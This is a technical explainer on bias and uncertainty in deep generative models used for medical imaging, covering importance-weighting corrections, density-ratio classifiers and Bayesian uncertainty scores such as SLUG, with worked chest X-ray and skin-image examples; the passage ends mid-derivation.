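# Uncertainty and bias in deep generative models used for healthcare decisions and anomaly detection

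## What a generative model learns and how it can be wrong

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as photographs, sound recordings, X-rays or patient records, and then produces new examples resembling them. Medical researchers use these models to enlarge scarce datasets and to test diagnostic software. A model trained on normal cases can also flag abnormal ones. The learned distribution never matches the real one exactly, and the mismatch can cause errors in any diagnosis, study result or alarm that depends on the model.

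Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes RadiT XL, a model trained on 1.2 million chest X-rays from seven public datasets. A user sets the patient's age, sex and race, the view and the findings, and the model generates a matching image. Three lung specialists looked at 50 generated and 50 real X-rays, and were close to chance at telling them apart.

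Suppose a hospital tests a new diagnostic program on generated X-rays to learn how it will perform in the hospital's own emergency department. The target distribution is the true distribution of the cases the decision concerns, which here are the X-rays this department will take. It reflects how many of them show pneumonia or healthy lungs, how old the patients are, and which machines take the images. The learned distribution is the one the generative model draws its samples from. The training data come from other institutions and have a third distribution. In the formulas below, p(x) is the target density at an image x and q(x) is the learned density.

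### How the models produce samples

The five families of generative model relevant here differ in how they produce a sample and in whether the likelihood can be computed. The likelihood is the probability density q(x) that the model assigns to an input x.

An autoregressive model generates an image one pixel at a time, drawing each pixel from a distribution that depends on the pixels before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact likelihood of the whole image. Sampling is slow because the model must generate the pixels in a fixed order.

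A normalizing flow draws random numbers z from a simple density p(z), usually a Gaussian, and passes them through an invertible function to produce a scan x. Inverting the function recovers z from any scan, so one can compute log q(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|. The last term accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around the scan. This likelihood is also exact, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that requiring an inverse restricts the design of the network.

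A variational autoencoder (VAE) also decodes random numbers z into an image, but its decoder has no inverse. Many values of z could have produced the same scan, and summing over all of them is not feasible. A second network, the encoder, therefore outputs plausible values of z for each scan. These give only a lower bound on the scan's log-likelihood, which training maximizes.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. The two networks train against each other, but this training does not produce a probability density. GANs may also sacrifice diversity for precision, according to *Adversarial Likelihood Estimation With One-Way Flows* (2023). In medicine, this would mean convincing images of too few kinds of patient.

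Training a diffusion model starts by adding noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains. The network learns to reverse these steps, so it can generate a new image from pure noise. The training objective is again a form of lower bound, and *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021), a review of all five families, lists the density as approximate. RadiT XL is a rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion models in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image. Although it is called a flow, it provides no ready likelihood for an X-ray, because it generates a compressed code that a separate decoder turns into the picture.

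### Three uses of a model

Generated samples are most often used to compute an average. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, trained a diffusion model, ChexGen, on about 960,000 pairs of X-rays and reports. They used some of its images as extra training data for diagnostic programs and others as synthetic test groups to check for demographic bias. The first use averages the training loss over the samples, and the second averages the error rate. A gap between q and p shifts these averages, and drawing more samples does not correct the shift because they all come from q.

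Averaging over many images does not help a clinician who looks at only one. The distribution of images given that patient's data matters instead, and a mismatch between the model's distribution and the true one may appear as a hallucination, which is plausible content that the patient, scan or recording does not support. Studies with human readers test something close to this. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025), three radiologists tried to tell real X-rays from generated ones and judged whether each image showed the intended abnormality. The second task is more relevant to patient care, but it is harder to score than one might expect. Ji and colleagues had two radiologists rate how well the image matched the report in 150 ChexGen cases, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the radiologists' mean ratings were 1.41 and 0.49.

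Scoring an input as normal or anomalous does not require sampling from the model. One trains the model on normal cases, computes the likelihood of each new input and treats a low value as a sign that the input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Errors in q cause false alarms where q is too low and missed anomalies where it is too high. Training data constrain q mainly in the regions they occupy, and anomalies lie outside those regions. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found models that assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs of animals and vehicles on which they had been trained.

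The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. A detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal scans would typically have an AUROC of 0.9 or more. But among 1,000 scans with ten anomalies, it would raise nine correct alarms and 99 false ones.

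Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated program gives a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20% should have it. The AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every risk this program states would make it poorly calibrated but leave its AUROC unchanged. Calibration in this sense does not apply to a raw likelihood, because it is a density and not a probability.

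### Bias and uncertainty

Suppose that an enlarged heart appears in 20% of the emergency department's X-rays, 30% of the training X-rays and 24% of the generated ones. Model bias is the systematic difference between a quantity computed under the learned distribution and the same quantity under the distribution of the training data, here −6 percentage points. Dataset bias is the difference between the distribution of the training data and the target distribution, here +10 points. The hospital's error is their sum, +4 points. A model that reproduced its training data perfectly would remove the model bias and so raise the error to 10 points.

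Dataset bias can come from the labels as well as from the choice of patients. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues criticize an earlier generator for relying on a single source of X-rays, and their own seven sources surely widen the coverage. But they reduced race to three categories, Asian, Black and White, and treated other entries as missing, so a user cannot ask RadiT XL for X-rays of a patient from any other group.

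A subgroup gap is a difference in error rates between groups of people. If a diagnostic program misses 10% of pneumonias in men and 18% in women, the gap is 8 percentage points. Either kind of bias can cause it, for instance when the training data contain few women or when the model reproduces their X-rays less accurately. A gap can also arise without either bias if the disease is harder to see in one group.

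Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and would remain even with a perfect model. For example, two patients may have the same hazy patch at the base of a lung, one from pneumonia and one from collapsed tissue, and the image alone is not enough to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, and more data or a better model would reduce it. If the training data include only five X-rays of a rare tumour, the tumour's appearance in generated images depends heavily on which five they are.

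Training the same model repeatedly can expose part of its epistemic uncertainty. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) keep the data and architecture fixed, train from many random starting points, and measure how far each learned distribution lies from the target. They define model uncertainty as the variance of that distance. They tested this on diffusion models with an artificial target, eight clusters of points on a ring, using 30 trainings for each setting. Networks with two or four blocks gave the most consistent results, those with one or eight varied more, and smaller training sets increased the variation.

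A model can be stable across retrainings and still be biased. In the same experiment, the networks with two and with four blocks were both stable, but the four-block networks produced significantly more realistic points over 44.2% of the range that Morales and colleagues compared. If thirty trained models all left out the same disease, they would be equally far from the target, and the variance of the distance would be zero. The variance would also be zero if each model left out a different disease of the same frequency, so the definition can miss serious disagreement between models.

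For a single number the relation is exact. Let m be the estimate from a trained model and μ the true value. Over retrainings,

E[(m − μ)²] = (E[m] − μ)² + Var(m),

that is, the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance. Retraining reveals only the variance. In the example of the enlarged hearts, every retrained model might put the share between 23.9% and 24.1%, and a million generated X-rays would give a 95% confidence interval less than 0.2 points wide. The true share would still be 20%.

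### Two distances, and a disease that disappears

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log ratio of one density to another, taken under the first:

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) between two distributions p and q is zero only if they are the same, has no upper limit, and changes in value when p and q are swapped. Training a generative model by maximum likelihood amounts to minimizing this divergence with the distribution of the training data as p and the model's distribution as q.

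The total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. It is half the total difference between the densities, and equally the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event A:

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx = max |p(A) − q(A)|.

This distance limits the error of an average. Let f(x) be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as whether a program flags the X-ray. The error of the average over the model is ∫ f(x) [p(x) − q(x)] dx. The region where p exceeds q contributes at most TV(p, q), reached when f equals 1 there. The rest contributes zero or less, so the error cannot exceed TV(p, q). Exchanging p and q gives the same limit for errors in the other direction.

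Suppose 1% of the target patients have a disease, and a model omits it but imitates the other 99% perfectly. The two distributions disagree most on the disease itself, which has probability 0.01 under p and 0 under q, so the total variation distance is 0.01. The model's average of any quantity between 0 and 1, taken over all patients, is therefore correct to within 0.01. But a training set of 100,000 generated X-rays would contain no cases of the disease, when it should contain about 1,000. The model also couldn't be used to estimate the share of diseased patients a program catches, because that figure is an average over the missing 1% alone. A clinician who relied on a generated image of such a patient would see an image without the disease. Of these uses, only the alarm might still work, because the disease would have zero density under the model and so stand out.

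Comparing images by eye is a poor way to detect a missing disease. Even a perfect judge shown an equal mix of real and generated images can be right with probability at most ½ + ½ TV(p, q), which is 50.5% in this example. The near-chance accuracy of the three specialists who examined RadiT XL therefore does not rule out a missing disease. Fifty images are also too few to reveal one. A random set of 50 real X-rays would contain no case of a 1% disease about three times in five, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also measured recall, an estimate of how much of the real distribution the generated images cover, and obtained about 0.85. Recall between two sets of real X-rays would usually be below 1 as well, so this figure does not mean that 15% of patients are missing or identify which ones might be.

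The KL divergence does penalise the omission, since KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever the model gives zero density to a region that the target contains. But the penalty can be small when the density is tiny rather than zero. If the model showed the disease once in 100,000 images instead of once in 100, the divergence would be only about 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits. A flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on small colour photographs needed 3.46 bits per dimension on test images, or roughly 10,600 bits per photograph, so an improvement of 0.09 bits would hardly change its score.

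Real models seem to come near this situation. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven image generators on chest X-rays, separately for each finding, because a good overall average may only reflect good images of healthy lungs. It used the Fréchet distance, which compares summary statistics of real and generated images and is lower for a closer match. The best model overall scored 44.6 on X-rays without findings and 199.5 on "Pleural Other", a catch-all for less common abnormalities of the lining of the lungs. That label applied to 2,024 of 237,388 training images, or 0.85%. Across 14 labels, the ranking by frequency and the ranking by quality had a correlation of 0.947. Part of this correlation may come from the measure, because the Fréchet distance tends to rise when it is calculated from few images, and rare findings supply few. Adding generated images to real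 ones had mixed effects on a classifier's AUROC for this finding, which was 0.74 with real images alone. It rose with three of the eleven generators and fell with six, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78.

### The 2019 formulation

In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) call a generative model biased when statistics computed from its samples differ systematically from those of the real data. They argue that every model in practical use is biased, because learning a distribution without bias is "either impossible or has prohibitive sample complexity", the latter meaning that it would take far too many examples. They cite Murray Rosenblatt's 1956 work on density estimates and a 2018 study of GANs by Arora, Risteski and Zhang. Intuitively, a finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and any rule for filling them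 pushes the density up in some places and down in others. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 dimensions, and a million examples leave nearly all of that space empty.

The claim concerns whole distributions, but an average can still be estimated without bias. For example, counting enlarged hearts in a random sample of real X-rays gives an unbiased estimate of their share, however badly anyone models the images. Many uses of a generative model amount to computing an average, so Grover and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct the average. They give more weight to the kinds of samples the model generates too rarely and less to those it generates too often. The correction addresses model bias, which they distinguish from dataset bias.

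They close by calling the ability to characterize a model's bias an important step towards using the model in high-stakes decisions, such as those in healthcare and robust anomaly detection. Their experiments used small photographs, handwritten characters and simulated robots, and involved no patients. Weighting can only change the relative shares of the images that the model produces, so it cannot add a disease that the model omits entirely.

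## Reweighting the samples of a biased model

Grover and colleagues correct an average by assigning each generated sample a number called an importance weight. The method needs only samples, so it also works for GANs, which provide no likelihood.

### How a classifier supplies the weights

Let f(x) be the quantity to average, for example 1 if a diagnostic program errs on scan x and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants the average under p, the density of real scans, but its samples come from the model's density q. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

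E_p[f(x)] = ∫ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] f(x) dx = E_q[w(x) f(x)], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Statisticians call this importance sampling. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is the target density at x divided by the learned density at x. The estimate is the average of w(x)f(x) over T scans drawn from the model. It is unbiased if the weights are exact and the model can produce every kind of scan that contributes to the target average.

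In practice, the hospital has a finite set of real scans and no formula for p, and many models provide no q. However, the weights depend only on the ratio of p to q, which may be simpler than either density. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, point out that a density is itself a ratio to some reference, usually a uniform one that looks nothing like the data. Real and generated samples tend to be much more alike. Both sets of chest X-rays contain ribs, lungs and a heart, so the ratio only has to describe where the sets differ.

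A classifier can learn this ratio from examples. Label the real scans 1 and the generated scans 0, and train a network to output c(x), the probability that scan x is real. If the training set holds n₁ real and n₀ generated scans, Bayes' theorem gives the output of the best possible classifier:

c(x) = n₁p(x) / [n₁p(x) + n₀q(x)].

Dividing c by 1 − c removes the common denominator and leaves n₁p(x)/[n₀q(x)]. Therefore

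w(x) = γ c(x) / [1 − c(x)], with γ = n₀/n₁.

A real classifier only approximates the best one, so its weights, written ŵ below, are estimates. The formula treats c as a probability, so the classifier must be calibrated. Grover and colleagues checked calibration on held-out images and found that their classifiers needed no adjustment. However, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) call such a check necessary but insufficient in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every scan in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated, but its weights all equal 1, so they leave the model's bias uncorrected.

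*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) lists further checks, including closure and ensemble stability. A closure test checks whether the weighted samples reproduce known features of the target, such as the ages of real patients who were not in the classifier's training data. Ensemble stability means that separately trained classifiers give similar weights.

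### A finding that the model generates too rarely

Suppose a finding is present in 2% of real scans and 0.5% of generated ones. Suppose also that scans with the finding look the same in both sets, as do scans without it. With equal numbers of real and generated scans, the best classifier gives a scan with the finding c = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A scan without the finding has a weight of 0.98/0.995 ≈ 0.985. Among 10,000 generated scans, the 50 with the finding count as 200 and the other 9,950 count as 9,800, which restores the 2% share. If the classifier trained on twice as many generated scans as real ones, c would be 2/3 for a scan with the finding, and γ = 2 would bring the weight back to 4.

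When c is high, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. At c = 0.9, the weight would be 9 and the estimated share would be 4.5%. The classifier also has few examples of rare findings to learn from. In a training set of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated scans, about 100 real and 25 generated ones would show the finding. Chance variation in those two counts alone gives the weight a 95% interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.2.

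The method is therefore not worth using to estimate the share itself. Counting the finding in the same 5,000 real scans gives the share to within about 0.4 percentage points, without any model. Weights are more useful for averages that need many varied images, such as the training loss of a diagnostic program.

If the model never generates the finding, the finding's weighted share is zero whatever the classifier outputs. The exact weights of the generated scans would all be 0.98, so their mean would fall short of 1 by 0.02, the probability of the finding. In principle we could detect the omission from this shortfall, but a 2% error in the estimated weights is enough to hide it.

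### Variants of the weights

Grover and colleagues describe three modifications. The self-normalized estimate divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights:

Σ ŵ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ ŵ(xᵢ).

This cancels any error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor, but it also cancels the shortfall that could have revealed a missing finding.

Flattening makes extreme weights less extreme by replacing each weight ŵ with ŵ^α, where α lies between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). In the example, α = 0.5 gives scans with the finding a weight of 2 and raises their share only to about 1%.

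Grover and colleagues clip the importance weights by raising every weight below a chosen value β to β. They set this lower limit because a confident classifier can give many generated images weights close to zero. Clipping more often sets an upper limit, which keeps a few samples from dominating the average.

They compared the variants on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an autoregressive model, PixelCNN++, and a GAN, SNGAN. The task was to estimate the averages of 2,048 image features from 10,000 generated images. The mean squared errors were:

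| Weights | PixelCNN++ | SNGAN |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0116 | 0.0026 |
| Unmodified | 0.0257 | 0.0015 |
| Self-normalized | 0.0046 | 0.0016 |
| Flattened, α = 0.25 | 0.0175 | 0.0011 |
| Flattened, α = 0.5 | 0.0335 | 0.0017 |
| Clipped, β = 1 | 0.0340 | 0.0170 |

Unmodified weights more than doubled the error for PixelCNN++, probably because they shared a common factor. Self-normalization, which cancels such a factor, brought the error well below that of no weighting. The flattening that worked best for SNGAN also made PixelCNN++ worse than no weighting, so only self-normalization was safe for both models. Most of the remaining error was bias. For PixelCNN++ with self-normalized weights, variance accounted for only 0.0003 of the 0.0046 error, so generating more images would hardly have helped.

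Some uses, such as preparing a set of images for radiologists to read, require images without weights. One can generate a batch of T images, compute their weights and keep one, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Repeating this yields samples from an approximation to the weighted model. In the example, batches of two raise the share of the finding from 0.5% to 0.8%, and batches of 100 raise it to 1.9%. This method requires generating T images for every one kept.

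Grover and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the weights are. They draw a new training set from the real images with replacement, generate fresh samples from the model and retrain the classifier. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the weights for an image give the interval for its weight. The interval reflects chance variation in the classifier's training data. It does not cover an error that all the retrained classifiers share, or the epistemic uncertainty of the generative model, which stays fixed.

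### When weighting improves the fit

Weighting turns the learned density q into a new density,

q_w(x) = q(x) ŵ(x) / Z, with Z = E_q[ŵ(x)].

The constant Z makes the new density integrate to 1. To see whether it fits the real data better, subtract its KL divergence from that of the original model. The terms in log p cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖q_w) = E_p[log q_w(x) − log q(x)] = E_p[log ŵ(x)] − log E_q[ŵ(x)].

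The fit therefore improves exactly when the mean log weight on real data exceeds the log of the mean weight on generated data, and it stays the same when the two are equal. With exact weights, the mean weight on generated data is 1 and its log is 0, so the improvement equals KL(p‖q). Grover and colleagues arrive at the same comparison, but a sign changes between two lines of their published derivation.

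In the example of the rare finding, if the weights of scans without the finding stay correct, a classifier that outputs 0.9 instead of the correct 0.8 for scans with the finding overshoots but still improves the fit. At an output of 0.95, the weight is 19, the share of the finding in the weighted model rises to 8.8%, and the fit is worse than with no weights. The weighted and unweighted models fit equally well at an output of about 0.91.

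The condition is harder to check on a sample, because the log of a sample mean tends to underestimate the log of the true mean, which makes the weights look better than they are. To avoid this error, Grover and colleagues suggest testing whether the mean weight and the mean log weight are each at least as high on real data as on generated data. Both tests follow from the exact condition by Jensen's inequality, so failing either rules out an improvement, but passing both does not prove one. None of this applies if the model omits a region of the real data entirely, because both divergences are then infinite.

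### The 2019 experiments

Grover and colleagues judged the weighted images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), among other measures. A network called Inception, trained to classify photographs, converts each image into 2,048 features. For a generated set S and a real set R, one computes the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features, and then

FID = ‖μ_S − μ_R‖² + Tr[Σ_S + Σ_R − 2(Σ_SΣ_R)^{1/2}].

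Two distributions with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero even if they differ in other ways.

On CIFAR-10, self-normalized weights lowered the FID of PixelCNN++ from 58.70 to 55.83 and that of SNGAN from 20.40 to 17.29. The FID between two separate sets of real photographs was 5.20, so the weights closed about 5% of the gap to real images for PixelCNN++ and 20% for SNGAN. Two other measures of image quality also improved for both models. But the classifier that supplied the weights used the same Inception features as the FID, which made the test favourable and meant it could not show whether the weights also corrected properties those features do not capture.

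Even after weighting, the confidence intervals around the scores excluded the reference values. Grover and colleagues concluded that their method reduces bias but does not eliminate it. When such a gap remains, they recommend training a stronger classifier or collecting more real data.

Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, resembles scarce medical data more closely. It has over 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. Grover and colleagues trained a GAN to produce variants of the characters, and then trained a program to recognize the characters. Recognition accuracy was 66.03% with real characters alone, 66.00% after adding unweighted generated ones and 68.18% after adding weighted ones. The standard errors over five training runs were at most 0.4 percentage points. With generated characters alone, accuracy was 44.31% without weights and 44.81% with them. The weighted characters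 were therefore useful when added to real ones, but a very poor replacement for them. A third experiment applied the weights to whole trajectories of simulated robots.

### Artifacts, extreme weights and missing regions

When Grover and colleagues ranked the generated characters by weight, poor ones usually came last. A few good characters also received very low weights. In one case, the classifier may have recognized the image as generated because of a tiny blurry speck that wouldn't bother a reader.

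A better classifier can make this problem worse. Suppose every generated scan contained a faint grid pattern that real scans never show. The exact density ratio would be zero for all of them, whatever disease they showed. Grover and colleagues reduced the effect by training the classifier on Inception features instead of raw pixels, which removes much of the fine detail. This is risky in medicine because Inception was trained on photographs. If its features do not capture a small nodule, the classifier will give scans with and without the nodule the same weight.

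Extreme weights also reduce the effective sample size, even when they are exact. With exact weights, T samples carry roughly as much information as T/E_q[w²] unweighted samples from the target. In the rare-finding example this is about 96% of T, but it falls steeply as the two distributions move apart. Few samples then lie in the region between them, which makes the ratio harder to learn. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes this as the density-chasm problem.

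Newer estimators learn the ratio better than a single classifier does. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) interpolates between the two distributions and tests the method on pairs of Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension. One version was more accurate than the other methods as the number of dimensions grew. But even accurate weights can still have high variance. For such a pair in just one dimension, E_q[w²] is e¹⁶, or almost nine million, so nine million samples with exact weights would be worth about one sample from the target.

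Drawing more samples also does not remove errors in the weights. *Scalable Inference-Time Annealing with Surrogate Likelihood Estimators* (2026) shows that when the density in the denominator of the weight only approximates the one that produced the samples, the self-normalized average converges to an average under a tilted target. This tilted target is the true target multiplied by the ratio of the actual density to the approximate one. The approximate weights still performed well on benchmark molecular systems, so a tilted target can be better than no correction.

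A hospital with few real scans can generate as many as it likes, but Awaya and colleagues show that training the classifier on ten generated scans for each real one can bias the weights. A boosted tree classifier typically starts from c = 0.5, which the factor γ = 10 turns into a weight of 10. Boosting takes small steps and stops early to prevent overfitting, so the final weights stay too close to 10 when they should be close to 1. Awaya and colleagues instead estimate a function v(x) by minimizing E_p[1/v(x)] + E_q[v(x)], which gives the two samples equal influence whatever their sizes. The minimum lies at v = √(p/q). Their Bayesian version also estimates the uncertainty of the ratio.

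The finding that the model omits remains out of reach of all these estimators, but one can at least locate it. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, replace p/q by

r(x) = 2p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

This ratio lies between 0 and 2 and equals 1 where the two densities agree. It is also twice the output of the best classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples. In the example, r is 1.6 for a scan with the finding, and it would be 2 if the model omitted the finding. That value would appear only when r is computed on real scans, since no generated scan would contain the finding. Xu and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, faces and gut microbe data. On the digits, even generators with good fidelity and coverage produced too many samples in some regions of the data. Unlike a single FID score, r can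 be compared with patients' recorded characteristics to find which kinds of case the model underrepresents.

For very rare diseases, there may be too few real cases to train any classifier. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative for when synthetic cases are used to enlarge a minority class. The method also generates synthetic majority cases, measures how much they distort the training loss compared with real ones, and applies the same correction to the minority class. It assumes that the generator makes similar errors in both classes. This is doubtful for a generator trained on common and rare findings together, because in Dutt and colleagues' chest X-ray results, image quality was lower for rarer findings.

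### Weights against a biased dataset

The weights correct the generated samples towards whatever real data the classifier receives. In the emergency-department example of the previous section, enlarged hearts made up 20% of the hospital's X-rays, 30% of the training X-rays and 24% of the generated ones. A classifier that compared generated with training X-rays would give the enlarged hearts a weight of 30/24, or 1.25. This would remove only the model bias, and it would increase the hospital's error by raising the share of enlarged hearts from 24% to 30%. If the hospital supplied its own X-rays as the real class, the weight would be 20/24, which would remove both biases. However, a hospital may have only a few hundred suitable images.

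Choi and colleagues also use a small representative dataset, but they correct the large biased dataset before the generative model trains on it. They train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and use its output to calculate a weight for each image in the biased one. The generative model then trains on both datasets, with the loss for each image from the biased dataset multiplied by its weight. The method doesn't require labels for sex, age or any other attribute, but the two datasets must cover the same kinds of people.

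They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with a biased set that was 90% female and a reference set that was half female. Because they had set these proportions, they could calculate the lowest possible cross-entropy, the loss that the classifier minimizes. It was 0.591, and the classifier reached 0.605. Compared with unweighted training, weighting reduced the discrepancy in the share of women by an average of 49.3% across four reference set sizes. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognizable faces.

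Choi and colleagues caution that they measured the share of women with another classifier, which was 98% accurate on real faces but could misjudge some generated ones. They also note that image quality fell slightly, and that the underrepresented group appeared more often but with less variety, because the model still learned it from few examples. A hospital that gave extra weight to a few dozen scans of a rare disease would face the same problem.

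The method works less well for diffusion models. Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset*, found that the classifier separated the datasets too confidently. In an experiment on faces, it gave more than 75% of the biased images weights below 0.01, so they had almost no effect on training. The noise that diffusion training adds to the images makes the two distributions overlap more, and their ratio is then easier to estimate. Kim, Na and colleagues therefore train a classifier for all noise levels and use a different weight at each. They also correct the direction in which the model learns to remove noise by adding the gradient of the log ratio, which points from the biased distribution towards the reference.

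With a CIFAR-10 reference set 5% the size of the biased set, the FID was 12.99 for unweighted training on all the data, 15.79 with fixed weights and 11.51 with the new method, so fixed weights were worse than none. With a reference set half the size of the biased set, the three values were 7.35, 4.28 and 4.06. Here fixed weights came close to the new method, and both were far better than unweighted training. Kim and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately on the smaller reference set. The FID was 13.27 with the noise-dependent weights alone and 11.62 with the gradient correction alone. Nearly all the benefit came from the gradient correction, and it is questionable whether that correction counts as weighting.

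Medical statisticians have also used the classifier in the opposite direction, to make real records resemble generated ones. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026) concerns predictions for cardiac-arrest patients in a target country whose records lack some of the measurements available in a source country. A generator fills in the missing values. A classifier then distinguishes the filled-in records from the source country's records, and the resulting ratio gives each source patient a weight. The weighted prediction errors for the source patients help correct the predictions for the target country. The weights have a mean of 1, as in the self-normalized estimate.

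### Changing how the model samples

If a diffusion model draws each class correctly but in the wrong proportions, adjusting the sampling process can correct them without discarding images. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) does this with a classifier. At each step, the classifier estimates which class the noisy image is likely to become, and the sampler steers towards classes that the model produces too rarely. The theory determines the strength of the steering, so it needs no tuning. About half of the imbalance remained after one round because the classifier was inaccurate. After a second round, the imbalance measured by the same classifier fell to the level of sampling noise, about 0.048 for 2,500 images, but it was still 0.074 when measured by a different classifier. The FID did not change.

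*Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (2025) also builds the weights into the sampler. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency reduced the variance of the class shares from 10⁻³ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Either approach could in principle raise the share of the rare finding above from 0.5% to 2%. However, any fault in how the finding looks would remain, and the model would produce four times as many faulty scans.

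Sampler settings alone can also change the proportions. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that some settings amplified the bias of the training data and others reduced it, though none removed it. Sample weights estimated under one setting may therefore be wrong under another, even with the same trained network.

*A Black-Box Debiasing Framework for Conditional Sampling* (Cui and Liu, 2025) addresses bias caused by finite training data. The distribution of the training data is correct on average over all possible training sets, but the generator's output depends nonlinearly on the data, so its average is biased. Cui and Liu combine several generated samples with weights chosen to reduce this bias, without access to the generator's internals. Their guarantee applies to the average over training sets. A hospital has only one training set, and its model's error may be larger or smaller than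 that average.

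## Skin images and the uncertainty of the model itself

Computing importance weights requires real images to compare with the generated ones. Another approach is to examine the trained network. If many settings of its parameters would fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs for a patient, the data did not determine that patient's output, and the model has epistemic uncertainty about it. Skin photographs are a good test of whether this uncertainty can warn of bias, because public collections contain few images of dark skin.

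### Dark skin and the encoder's variance

López-Pérez, Hauberg and Feragen (2025), in *Are generative models fair?*, trained VAEs on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. Annotators had labelled skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The researchers compared light skin (types 1–2) with dark skin (types 5–6), using three training sets of 1,668 images each, one all light, one half light and half dark, and one all dark. Each VAE encoded and decoded 500 light and 500 dark test photographs, and its error was the mean squared difference between original and reconstruction. They ran the experiment ten times.

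Each group's error fell as its share of the training set rose. Light skin still had the lower error after training on equal numbers of images, so a shortage of images explains only part of the gap. Differences in disease may explain more of it, since the two groups had similar shares of broad disease categories but quite different shares of specific diagnoses. In the published examples, the lesions on light skin have clear edges, while those on dark skin are diffuse rashes, which may be harder to reconstruct on any skin tone.

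A VAE has a built-in measure of uncertainty. For each photograph x, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for the code z. López-Pérez and colleagues found that σ had a similar distribution for light and dark test images, whichever training set they used. As the share of dark training images rose, σ fell for both groups.

σ(x) describes which codes could have produced the photograph if the network's weights are correct, so it leaves out any doubt about the weights. The encoder also learned to output σ from the training images alone, and nothing in that training forces it to output a large value for an unfamiliar photograph.

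### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Three of the same researchers and two others later derived a score called SLUG (Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty Global) from the model's weights. They present it in *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content* (López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues, 2025).

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution gives the probability of each setting of the weights θ after seeing the data. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ̂. For a single weight, let L be the negative log of the posterior. Near its minimum,

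L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) + ½ h (θ − θ̂)²,

where h is the curvature. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), so it is approximately a Gaussian with variance 1/h. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the data fix the weight quite precisely. A curvature of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 10, and the weight could then move a long way with little effect on the fit.

For a whole network, the curvature is a matrix with one row and one column per weight. SLUG uses an approximation to it called the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix,

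G = Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀ H(xᵢ) J(xᵢ),

with the sum taken over the training images. J(x) contains the change in each output value per small change in each weight, and H(x) is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. With ten million weights, G would have 10¹⁴ entries. An earlier algorithm, Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty, therefore keeps only its leading eigenvectors, the columns of a matrix U. These are the directions in which the training data constrain the weights most. The algorithm treats those directions as known and all others as equally uncertain, which gives

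SLUG(x) = Tr[J(x) (I − UUᵀ) J(x)ᵀ].

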